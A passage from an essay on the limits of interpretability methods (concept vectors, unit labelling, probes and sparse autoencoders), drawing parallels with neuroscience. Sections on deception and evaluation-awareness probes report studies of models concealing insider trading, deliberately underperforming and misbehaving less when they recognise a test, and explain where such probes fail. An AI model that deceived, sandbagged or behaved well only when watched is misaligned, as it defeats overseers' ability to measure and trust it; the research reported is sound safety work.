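The method can also give a false positive for stripes. Suppose that only grass raises the zebra score, and that the stripe pictures contain a little more grass than the random ones. With stripes on one axis and grass on the other, the arrow might be (0.95, 0.31), while the gradient is (0, 1) for every picture. Their dot product is then 0.31 for every picture, and because this is positive, the result is 100 per cent even though stripes have no effect. Kim and colleagues compare their results with arrows made from random pictures, which guards against chance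 results but not against a consistent link between stripes and grass.

Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, labels single units in vision networks. Such a unit produces a map with one activation for each region of the picture. The method marks the places where the activation is in the unit's top 0.5 per cent and compares them with objects that people have outlined and named. For unit *k* and concept *c*, the overlap across all the pictures is

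$$\text{overlap}(k, c) = \frac{|M_k \cap L_c|}{|M_k \cup L_c|}$$

where *M* is the area marked for the unit and *L* the area labelled with the concept. The unit gets the label with the largest overlap, provided it is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit's marked area covers 1,000 pixels, 300 of them on dogs and 700 on grass, and the pictures contain 3,000 pixels of dog and 20,000 of grass. Dog scores 300/3,700, or 0.081, and grass scores 700/20,300, or 0.034. The unit is labelled a dog unit, although less than a third of its marked area falls on dogs.

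Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) report in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that the usual set of labelled pictures covers more than 1,190 objects, parts, colours, scenes and textures. A unit that responds to anything else gets the name of whichever listed concept overlaps best with its responses, or no name.

### Change the data and the concept changes

Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that researchers have almost always chosen their pictures according to which collections already had concept labels. That is largely a choice of convenience.

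One study tested how much the choice of labelled pictures matters by explaining the same network twice, once with ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and once with Pascal (10,103 pictures). The network sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. With Network Dissection, 60 of 123 units got very different labels from the two collections. For example, one unit was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The label from one collection usually scored below 0.04 in the other, so the units were not simply responding to both things.

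They also used each collection to compute concept activation vectors for 32 concepts that appear in both. The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet the vectors separated pictures with the concept from pictures without it reasonably well. The collections differ in what they contain (dogs appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal pictures but 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k ones), which probably explains part of the disagreement.

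The low similarity may exaggerate that disagreement. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, explain that activations vary a great deal in a few directions and hardly at all in most others, so two probes can point in different directions and still sort examples in the same way. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 0.01 along another, and two probes have weights of (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8. If each axis counts in proportion to its variance, the similarity is

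$$\frac{100 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 9}{100 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 9} \approx 0.998$$

In the language model that Ying and colleagues studied, the weighted measure explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well a probe transferred to new data, while the ordinary measure explained 56 per cent. The unit labels are therefore stronger evidence than the vectors are that the choice of pictures matters.

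The same problem arises when nobody supplies a list of concepts. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences through BERT. The sentences came from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For a given unit, they looked at the ten sentences from each of these four sources that activated it most.

Unit 221 seemed to have an obvious meaning in each source. Among the Quora questions, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets they described events and began with a date, and in the novels they described somebody taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Annotators judged 25 units without knowing whether they were looking at the top-activating sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern for 80 per cent of the units, compared with 14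 per cent of the random sets. But the units averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the four sources. Randomly chosen directions in the layer's activations looked just as meaningful as units.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the sources, whose sentences occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. Sentences about similar things also lie close together there, so the furthest sentences in any direction tend to share a topic. Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers looked for these by checking whether a word became steadily more or less common as a unit's activation rose. This happened for 23 to 30 per cent of unit–word pairs in a single source, but for only 1.9 per cent in all four. By chance it would happen for 1.7 per cent in one source and almost never in all four, so there were real regularities. But most of those a researcher found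 in one source would not have held in all four.

BERT and the scene classifier are old and small by current standards, but researchers have since found the same weakness in probes of much larger language models.

### Is the model aware of a test, or of multiple-choice questions?

A language model that can tell when it is being tested might behave better during tests than in ordinary use. Researchers have therefore trained probes to distinguish test prompts from real ones. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained 480 probes, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers, and compared the best with simple rules based on the prompt's length or on special symbols. These checks ruled out some rival explanations, but test questions also tend to have a rigid format, such as four lettered answers, that real requests usually lack.

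Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated evaluation from format using four groups of prompts and Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion adjustable parameters. She trained one probe on the usual contrast between exam questions and casual requests, and another on all four groups, where format did not predict the label.

| Prompts | From a test? | Exam format? | Classed as a test by the usual probe (%) | Classed as a test by the probe trained on all four groups (%) |
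|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Yes | Yes | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from a dialogue test | Yes | No | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Real requests | No | No | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Real requests rewritten as exam questions | No | Yes | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The usual probe was clearly detecting the exam format. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone, without that format, had almost no effect on the probe.

The retrained probe's success is harder to interpret. The opening line of a dialogue contains little to show that it comes from a test, and both groups of real requests come from the same collection of chatbot conversations. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise what people ask chatbots about. Devbunova calls the dialogue set only a proxy. She also tried both probes on 920 prompts from collections designed to test whether models refuse harmful requests, and neither probe classed any of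 them as tests. By her account, the 2025 probes consistently classed safety tests as tests. The models differ too, but probes with the same name seem to measure different things.

This affects studies that use such probes to take measurements. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) scored probes in models of different sizes and reported that awareness of tests grows predictably with size. If the probes partly detect format, part of the trend may arise because larger models represent format more clearly.

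### Is the model lying, or disobeying?

Probes for deception show the same pattern. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method in detail. The researcher takes a sentence stating a simple fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and puts it once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the sentence. The researcher gives it no data from the last five word-pieces of the sentence, so that it can't rely on whether the completed statement is true.

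In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested such probes on cases where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. The probes reached an AUROC above 0.96. (AUROC is the probability that a random deceptive answer gets a higher score than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2, a Google model, varying how they trained them. The wording of the two instructions that define deception explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in the probes' performance, while the layer explained 2.7 per cent and the choice of facts 2.5 per cent. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, the instructions explained 71.0 per cent. The experimenter's definition of deception therefore had much more influence than the technical choices.

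On one set of lies told under pressure, the standard probe scored 0.374, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe whose instructions described lying under pressure scored 0.697. Averaged over ten datasets, the standard probe scored 0.689, the best single alternative 0.721, and the best matched probe for each dataset 0.797. The last figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best probes after seeing the scores. But matched probes also often beat the standard one in further tests on synthetic examples, where the researchers knew the kind of deception beforehand.

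Ying and colleagues tested probes for truth in Llama 3.3. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as facts about the world, worked well on others, such as logic or events in novels. But they scored only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. They did equally badly when the model was told to speak as a dishonest person, so that a true statement broke the instructions. A probe trained on that last situation scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so it had evidently learned something closer to whether a statement was what the user asked for than to whether it was true.

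In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) designed tests to separate truth from three things that usually accompany it. In one test, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The true answer appears in round brackets and a false one in square brackets, so a probe for obedience and a probe for truth will give different results. Another test uses earlier examples to make a false answer more likely than the true one. In a third, the model plays a character who privately believes something false but is not instructed to say it. Each of the eight published probes they tested failed at least one of these tests.

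The researchers' own probe passed all three tests, which is encouraging. But its training data included answers that conflict with instructions, so the test with brackets was not entirely new to it. Three tests also cannot rule out rival concepts nobody has thought of yet.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues want a probe to flag a false statement a model makes while playing a flat-earther, because the user still reads something false. Natarajan and colleagues say that AI companies would prefer probes that do not flag harmless role-play. No probe can do both, and more data won't settle which is correct.

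Training probes on more varied data can fix some of these failures. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, studied Gemma 3 models of several sizes and found that probes scoring above 0.96 on clean test data failed when the data changed. After training on text in varied styles, they averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not seen. So the models' activations had contained the necessary information, and the probes had failed because their training set was too narrow. Ying and colleagues likewise found that a single probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying in their study did well on every one. In both cases, a researcher first had to notice which situations were missing from the training data.

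### A feature that works but hardly shows

Even a complete set of inputs may give a distorted picture of a network, because some features take up much more of its activity than others. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was whether one particular entry was 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to compute both perfectly on lists not used in training.

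Lampinen, Chan and colleagues later reported in *Representation biases* (2025) that the easy feature in this experiment explained over 50 per cent of the variance in the last layer before the output and the hard feature only about 5 per cent, although both were equally important to the network's task.

A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has to report an input *A* and also the XOR of two inputs *X* and *Y*, like the sum digit in the microprocessor's adder. It can represent *A* with one unit that copies it. For XOR it needs two units, and there is more than one way to build them:

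| *X* | *Y* | XOR | Design 1: *X* only | Design 1: *Y* only | Design 2: at least one | Design 2: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first design, the network adds its two units to get XOR. In the second, it subtracts the "both" unit from the "at least one" unit. If all inputs are equally likely, the unit for *A* has a variance of 1/4, and *A* explains all of it. Each XOR unit is at 1 in a quarter or three quarters of cases, so its variance is 3/16. Knowing the value of XOR shifts a unit's average by one half, which explains a variance of 1/16. The shares of the whole layer's variance are therefore

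$$A: \frac{1/4}{1/4 + 3/16 + 3/16} = 40\% \qquad\qquad \text{XOR}: \frac{1/16 + 1/16}{1/4 + 3/16 + 3/16} = 20\%$$

The remaining 40 per cent consists of by-products of computing XOR, such as which of the two inputs was 1. The first design discards whether equal inputs were both 0 or both 1, while the second discards which input was 1 when they differ. Two networks could therefore compute the same thing and still look different.

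In the real networks, the order of learning widened the gap in variance, because networks learn easy features first and features learned first take up more variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared. They confirmed that the networks used both features by pushing the activations along each feature's direction, which changed the answer for that feature but not for the other.

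These were mostly small networks with artificial tasks, and the bias was not universal. One common type of vision network favoured shape over colour, although colour was easier to learn. But the 2025 paper cites similar findings in larger models with more natural training data.

Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect" in which a whole field concentrates on features that produce strong signals. The risk is greatest for methods that look for the largest patterns of variation, including many data-driven ones. Probes are much less affected because they are decoders. In the example, a linear probe for XOR would be 100 per cent accurate in either design. But a researcher would have to think of testing for XOR, and apply the probe after the network had computed it. A logistic probe trained on *X* and *Y* themselves would end up with weights of zero and could not decode XOR.

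### Which lessons do researchers take from neuroscience?

Several groups have compared interpretability with neuroscience, but they don't all draw the same lesson. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, who had both trained in neuroscience, argued that interpretability relied too much on intuition. One of their two examples was the habit of explaining a network through units with recognisable preferences. They asked researchers to turn intuitions into hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They objected to weak tests of chosen concepts, not to choosing concepts.

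Martina Vilas and colleagues argued in 2024 that critics of interpretability were repeating objections that cognitive neuroscience had already faced. They proposed borrowing that field's methods for building explanations, including separating what a system computes from how it computes it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparently meaningful activity because it tested a great many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues recommend checking any finding against a network with random weights, but they consider this check very easy to pass.

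Their main concern is that the data often can't single out one explanation. In statistics, a model is identifiable if different parameters θ always predict different observations:

$$\theta \neq \theta' \;\Rightarrow\; P_\theta \neq P_{\theta'}$$

The two designs for XOR fail this condition if a researcher sees only inputs and outputs. She can tell them apart by looking at the units, but recordings from inside a network can be ambiguous too. If two pathways can each produce the answer alone, removing either one doesn't change the answer, and a researcher who activates one of them may think she has found the only mechanism. This goes beyond the streetlight problem, because even a perfect set of inputs may fit several explanations. It also makes the choice of inputs more important, since only some inputs will distinguish the explanations that can be told apart.

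Hu and colleagues draw on neuroscience mainly to ask what a finding implies. They distinguish the steps from "this information is present" to "the system uses it" to "this is what the part does". In one of their examples, temporarily silencing a brain region in a zebra finch immediately impairs its singing, but a finch with permanent damage to the same region recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits, so its effect does not show what the region itself contributes. The same caution applies to switching off part of an artificial network.

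Of these comparisons, the 2025 paper by Lampinen and colleagues comes closest to the streetlight problem, but it uses artificial networks to warn neuroscientists rather than using neuroscience to warn researchers who probe artificial networks. The other comparisons support more cautious inference in general, but they are weaker evidence that choosing concepts in advance is itself the mistake.

### The case for probes

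Neuroscientists who showed bars to a cat wanted to know what its cells respond to, and a short list of stimuli seriously limited what they could learn. Someone who wants to know whether a model is lying has a narrower question, so it doesn't matter to her that a probe for lying doesn't detect pool tables. Leaving out other concepts is much less of a problem when the researcher needs only one and can name it.

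A probe also takes little compute to run, since it needs only one weighted sum for each set of activations. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same kind of deception, the probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. An organisation that knows which kind of deception it fears can therefore train a probe for that kind, as Natarajan and colleagues recommend.

Mislabelling remains a danger, and success on new data protects against it only if those data separate the concept from features that usually accompany it. A probe that detects exam format will keep working on new exams in that format. Devbunova notes that earlier test-awareness probes had generalised across datasets, but that few of those datasets separated tests from their usual format. A single test in which obedience and truth diverge can be more informative than ten datasets in which they go together.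 Fetz's critic proposed much the same remedy for cells in motor cortex.

Researchers can use a probe that passes such tests to check directly whether a model is lying. The probe is most reliable for lies like those that researchers could stage and label. If a model lied in a way that nobody had anticipated, the probe might fail to detect it and give the same reading as for an honest answer.

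## Can the problem be escaped more easily in an artificial network than in a brain?

An artificial network is in several ways much easier to study than a brain. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, uses this to answer people who think nobody will ever understand large networks. He expects networks to be a good deal easier to understand than organisms, which biologists are still trying to understand, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. Our access to networks supports this argument better than their design does. People designed the layers and the training procedure, but training set the weights, and nobody chose them to be readable. Potts also concedes that, as of August 2025, gains in safety had come mostly from testing how models behave rather than from looking inside them.

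The advantages help with different streetlight errors:

| Advantage | Error it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit is visible | Omission of quiet units, or of units that don't respond to the test stimulus | Which properties to look for |
| Inputs are cheap and almost unlimited | Omission of stimuli, and mislabelling if the inputs separate the rival names | Which inputs to try |
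| Interventions are exact and repeatable | Assuming that the system uses a property it merely carries | What the altered part does |
| Training data often define "natural" input | Omission and mislabelling caused by unrepresentative stimuli | Whether real use resembles training |

Researchers can give an artificial network far more inputs than they can show an animal. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fitted one of their models to a network's responses to 500 million word-pieces in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor. Showing an animal 500 million pictures at ten a second would take 19 months without a break. The network also gives the same activations each time it receives the same input, so researchers don't need to repeat inputs and can't attribute the variance their description leaves unexplained to noise.

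A researcher can switch off part of an artificial network, record the effect, and restore the network exactly, whereas an animal may learn or recover in the meantime. But the effect can still be hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that when researchers remove one component of a language model, later components partly make up for it within the same run, and that the amount of this self-repair varies from input to input. A small effect may therefore mean that the component does little, or that later components made up for its removal.

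For natural input, network researchers can use a complete record of what a model was trained on, while no physiologist has such a record of an animal's experience. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, studied Pythia, a small language model, using the first 8 billion word-pieces of its training text. However, companies often keep the training text of commercial models private, and chat models are used mainly in conversations, which look rather different from most web pages.

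Jonas and Kording had most of these advantages with their simulated chip. More programs would have helped them, but they didn't look for addition in any of their analyses. To find the adder, they would have needed either the idea of an adder or a method that could lead them to that idea.

### Sorting activations without labels

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt at such a method. They are the counterpart of the decompositions that separated responses to music from responses to speech in the auditory cortex. The idea comes partly from vision science, where Olshausen and Field used a similar decomposition in 1996 to model how the brain processes images.

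A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more features than it has units, by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. If only a few features are active at a time, the directions can overlap without causing much confusion. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover them by rewriting each list of activations *x* as

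$$\hat{x} = b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

Each *d* is a direction of length 1, or one entry in the dictionary, and each *z* is zero or positive and gives the strength of that entry for this input. Training looks for the directions and strengths that minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,(z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_m)$$

averaged over a large body of text. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, which pushes most of the strengths to zero, and λ sets how heavy it is. Some newer versions instead keep a fixed number of the strongest entries and set the others to zero.

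The brain researchers described 11,065 voxels with six components, but a sparse autoencoder's dictionary usually has more entries than there are units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries with between 768 and 98,304 entries on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Each list of activations from that layer has 768 numbers. In the largest dictionary, about 44 entries were active at a time.

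The training uses no labels. Afterwards a person, or more often another language model, reads the texts that activate an entry most and names it. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) mention early examples such as "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers". They also describe a more surprising find, made with a closely related method. A language model had to write a rhyming couplet whose first line, about a carrot, ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had started the second, entries for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and the researchers confirmed it with interventions. A probe could also have detected "rabbit" there, but only if someone had thought to look for it.

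### What the penalty prefers

No concepts appear in the objective, but it still favours some descriptions over others. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can have one for each colour and one for each shape, while a dictionary with nine can have one for every combination, such as "blue square".

Suppose blue and square are directions at right angles, and a blue square activates each with strength 1. With separate entries, the penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A single "blue square" entry, pointing halfway between the two directions, gives an equally good reconstruction with a strength of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is 29 per cent lower. If enough entries are available, training will therefore favour the combinations, even if the network itself handles colour and shape separately.

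The same sum explains why these dictionaries have trouble with categories inside other categories. If "dog" and "labrador" were separate entries, both would have to be active for every labrador. Having one entry for labradors and another for all other dogs gives a smaller sum. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that in an optimal dictionary no entry is active only when another one is, unless the two point in the same direction. This explains why other researchers found an entry for words beginning with S that isn't active for "short", which has its own entry. So a researcher who finds no general "dog" entry can't conclude that the network has no general representation of dogs, because the objective favors dictionaries without such an entry.

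The size of the dictionary determines how finely it divides things. When Leask and colleagues compared their two smallest dictionaries, 657 of the 1,536 entries in the larger one had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smaller one. One of these new entries responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary therefore divided some things more coarsely and had no entries at all for others.

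Larger dictionaries had the opposite fault. Leask and colleagues took one with 49,152 entries and trained a second sparse autoencoder on the entries themselves. It broke an "Einstein" entry into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. In a check on 1,000 entries, a language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right entry from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. Although the parts explained only about 55 per cent of the variance in the entries, "Einstein" was clearly not a basic unit. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives the correct list, and recommend trying several. Making the dictionary ever larger won't settle the matter. Dorrell points out that with unlimited room, one entry for every data point would be an optimal solution, which would explain nothing.

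### The same data, a different dictionary

Two training runs can produce different dictionaries even when the text and the dictionary size are the same. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. They counted an entry as shared if its counterpart pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, for both reading the activations and writing them back). With 131,000 entries for a layer of Llama 3 8B, the two dictionaries shared only 30 per cent. With about 33,000 entries for Pythia, they shared 42 per cent. After seven more were trained for Pythia, an average of about 35 per cent of a dictionary's entries still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these entries had clear meanings, so a researcher who trains only one dictionary will probably miss some readable features.

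The instability depends partly on the version of the method. Dictionaries trained with the penalty above were more consistent than those that keep a fixed number of entries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well after fairly little training, but its entries become more reproducible with more data. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that groups of entries from different runs can cover the same region of the activation space even when the individual entries differ. It may therefore be safer to say that a region has to do with chemistry than that a particular entry means "sodium".

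*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes counting a method as identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data would give approximately the same dictionary and strengths, apart from the order and sign of the entries. But two runs can agree and both be wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

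### The text matters as much as the pictures did

Just as a photograph collection without insects can't reveal a response to insects, a sparse autoencoder can't learn a feature that its training text hardly ever activates. This can matter for behavior that developers care about, such as refusing harmful requests. Earlier researchers had identified a "refusal direction" in the activations of chat models that is closely tied to whether they refuse such requests. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* describes sparse autoencoders trained on a small chat model from the Qwen family. When the training data was web text, no small, readable set of dictionary entries added up to the refusal direction. Training on chat data gave much better results. The post presents these results as preliminary, but the comparison is clean because the network was the same in both cases.

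Specialised text can also improve the fit. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (*Resurrecting the Salmon*, 2025) trained dictionaries on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These explained roughly 15 to 20 per cent more variance than general-purpose dictionaries of the same size, and had entries for conditions such as infectious mononucleosis. O'Neill and colleagues argue that researchers should give up on dictionaries that cover everything. That makes sense for someone who already knows the subject is medicine, but is less useful to someone who doesn't know where to look, because choosing the subject is another way of choosing the stimuli.

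A label can also fail when the text changes. Dorrell tested whether the entries of a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder trained on web pages still met the conditions for an optimal dictionary on other kinds of text. He found no violations among about 14 million pairs of entries on the original text, and none on English Wikipedia, but he did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One entry that responded to islands and beaches in web pages became active inside nested indentations in code. Someone who had named it from web pages would have had no reason to expect this. Dorrell's test is an easy way to detect that a dictionary no longer fits, though a dictionary that passes could still be wrong, since the conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

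*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* looked at whether a model recognises that a question has an answer. The dictionary entries for this property transferred inconsistently to new kinds of question, and ordinary probes outperformed them on the kind of question the probes were trained on. So training without labels doesn't by itself make a finding more general.

### The part that is left over

Every sparse autoencoder leaves some of the activations unreconstructed. Leask and colleagues' largest dictionary was 128 times the size of the smallest, but its error was only 58 per cent lower. Researchers sometimes call the remainder "dark matter". O'Neill and colleagues describe evidence that a simple linear formula can predict much of it from the activations, which suggests that it contains features the dictionary has missed and isn't just noise. They also note that Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic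 model, could list every London borough, but a 34-million-entry dictionary covered only about 60 per cent of them.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features either. Like Jonas and Kording, Korznikov and colleagues ran their test on a system where they knew the answer. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each sparse autoencoder 3,200 entries. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. The autoencoders found almost only the most common features.

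The features in this test were random directions, which may be harder to recover than those in a trained network. When all features were equally common, one type recovered nearly all of them, so the method doesn't always fail. But the bias towards common features is worrying, because some of the properties researchers most want to find, such as an intention to deceive, may be rare in ordinary text. Olshausen similarly complained that electrodes favour cells that fire often.

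The names of the entries need checking too, because reading only the strongest examples carries the same risk as it did with BERT's units. Méloux and colleagues cite a study in which sparse autoencoders produced apparently interpretable entries from language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing.

In a related check on real models, Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders in which either the directions or the patterns of activity stayed at or near random starting values. These scored 0.87 on a standard measure of interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. Such scores are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the network's own features. However, the check is somewhat harsher on trained autoencoders than it sounds, because one of the three random versions let each direction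 move as long as its similarity to its starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. That means a direction could reach a similarity of 0.6 to some true feature, whereas two random directions in that 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

### Known and unknown concepts

Large tests in 2025 found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods at several practical tasks. One of them, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 113 sets of labelled text and found that classifiers that used the dictionary entries did no better than probes on the original activations. Another found that asking a model to talk about a topic worked better than increasing the activation of the matching entry. Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded by giving its work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

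Peng and colleagues think these results are less damaging than they look, because in every case the researchers began with a concept they could name. A dictionary's reconstruction can't contain more information about a text than the activations it came from, so a probe on the activations has a built-in advantage. They argue that sparse autoencoders are more useful when the researcher is trying to discover the concept. In one study, researchers wanted to know what makes people click on a headline. They selected the dictionary entries that predicted clicks, had a language model name them, and used the names as hypotheses. These hypotheses did better than those from several other methods, including asking a language model directly.

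Their best point is that once a researcher has used an entry to form the hypothesis that surprise attracts clicks, they can label the headlines for surprise and test it without using the sparse autoencoder again. If the entry was unreliable or badly named, the test will probably show it. Neuroscientists likewise tested the music component with synthetic sounds made to challenge it.

Testing hypotheses can catch a dictionary's false leads but not its omissions. If the dictionary has no entry for something, there is no hypothesis to test, and the missing boroughs and the refusal direction show that this happens even with things the model plainly knows or does. A sparse autoencoder is therefore a reasonable way to get ideas, but a poor basis for saying that a model has no representation of deception. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge the view that the most important problems involve concepts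 people can already name. Someone who wants to monitor a model for lying can already name the concept, and would do better to start with a probe.

### Why a unit may mean less than a neuron

The first row of the table above shows that every unit in an artificial network is visible, but this helps less if single units are the wrong things to look at. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue that biology tends to make single neurons interpretable, while single units in artificial networks often aren't. They attribute this mainly to the fact that neurons can't fire a negative number of spikes and that spikes use energy.

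A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose two neurons have to represent two independent variables, *A* and *B*, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. In one arrangement, each neuron represents one variable. In the other, the two are mixed:

$$\text{separate: } A + 1, \;\; B + 1 \qquad\qquad \text{mixed: } \frac{A + B}{\sqrt{2}} + \sqrt{2}, \;\; \frac{A - B}{\sqrt{2}} + \sqrt{2}$$

The added constants are the smallest that keep the firing from going below zero. Both codes carry the same information. If energy use is measured as the average squared activity, the separate code uses 2.67 and the mixed code 4.67, or 75 per cent more. Without the rule against negative firing, neither code would need the constants, and both would use 0.67. Giving each variable its own neuron therefore saves no energy, by this measure, in a system that can use negative values.

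In many language models, the lists of activations that pass from layer to layer can be negative, and nothing in the design forces a feature to line up with a single unit. But the difference from the brain is one of degree. Many networks contain units that can't go below zero, and Whittington and Dorrell note that such units produce more brain-like and more separate responses. The brain doesn't always separate its variables either, as the mixed tuning in motor cortex shows. Hu and colleagues cite a study of the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode the variables of a task after excluding the neurons selective for them. Whittington and Dorrell say their case is far from proven and weakest for areas like vision, where nobody knows what algorithm the brain uses.

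If they are right, a neuron's tuning curve is more likely than a language model unit's to describe something the system treats as a single thing. Network researchers can compensate by looking for directions instead, but they then have to choose how to find them, which brings in much of the freedom described above.

### Models that recognise a test

An animal can find a stimulus strange, but a language model can also work out what the stimulus is for. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline and 0.5 for guessing. In the same year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it suspected it was being tested in about 13 per cent of the conversations staged by an automated auditor.

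These figures measure different things. Needham and colleagues asked the models directly, and the question may have prompted a suspicion that would not otherwise have arisen. Anthropic counted only suspicions that appeared in the model's words, so its figure could be too low. Measurements from activations are even less settled, because Devbunova's two 2026 probes disagreed completely about the same dialogue prompts.

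Recognition matters if it changes what the model does. Bronson Schoen and colleagues, in a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported causal evidence that models behave covertly less often when they are aware of being tested, and more often when they are not. Suppose, for example, that a model recognises 80 per cent of tests. It misbehaves in 1 per cent of the tests it recognises and 10 per cent of the others, and in real use, which it never mistakes for a test, it also misbehaves 10 per cent of the time. The tests will then show a rate of

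$$0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 2.8\%$$

which is less than a third of the true figure.

This resembles the trouble with gratings, because a response to constructed input need not predict the response to natural input. But researchers can measure how a grating differs from a photograph and correct some of the difference, whereas a prompt can match real requests in topic, length and style and still contain an unnoticed sign that it is a test, such as a password left too conveniently in a file. Human volunteers in a brain scanner also know they are in an experiment, so the problem isn't unique to networks. Hubel and Wiesel didn't have to worry that a cell in the cat's visual cortex was responding to the purpose of a slide.

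Researchers can reduce the problem by replaying real conversations, which are the natural stimuli of a chat model. They can run enough of them to find rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs in one conversation out of 100,000, a researcher needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case, which is more trials than any physiologist could run. Researchers can then change one detail of a real conversation at a time to see what the behaviour depends on, although each change makes the conversation a little less natural.

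### Checking a label

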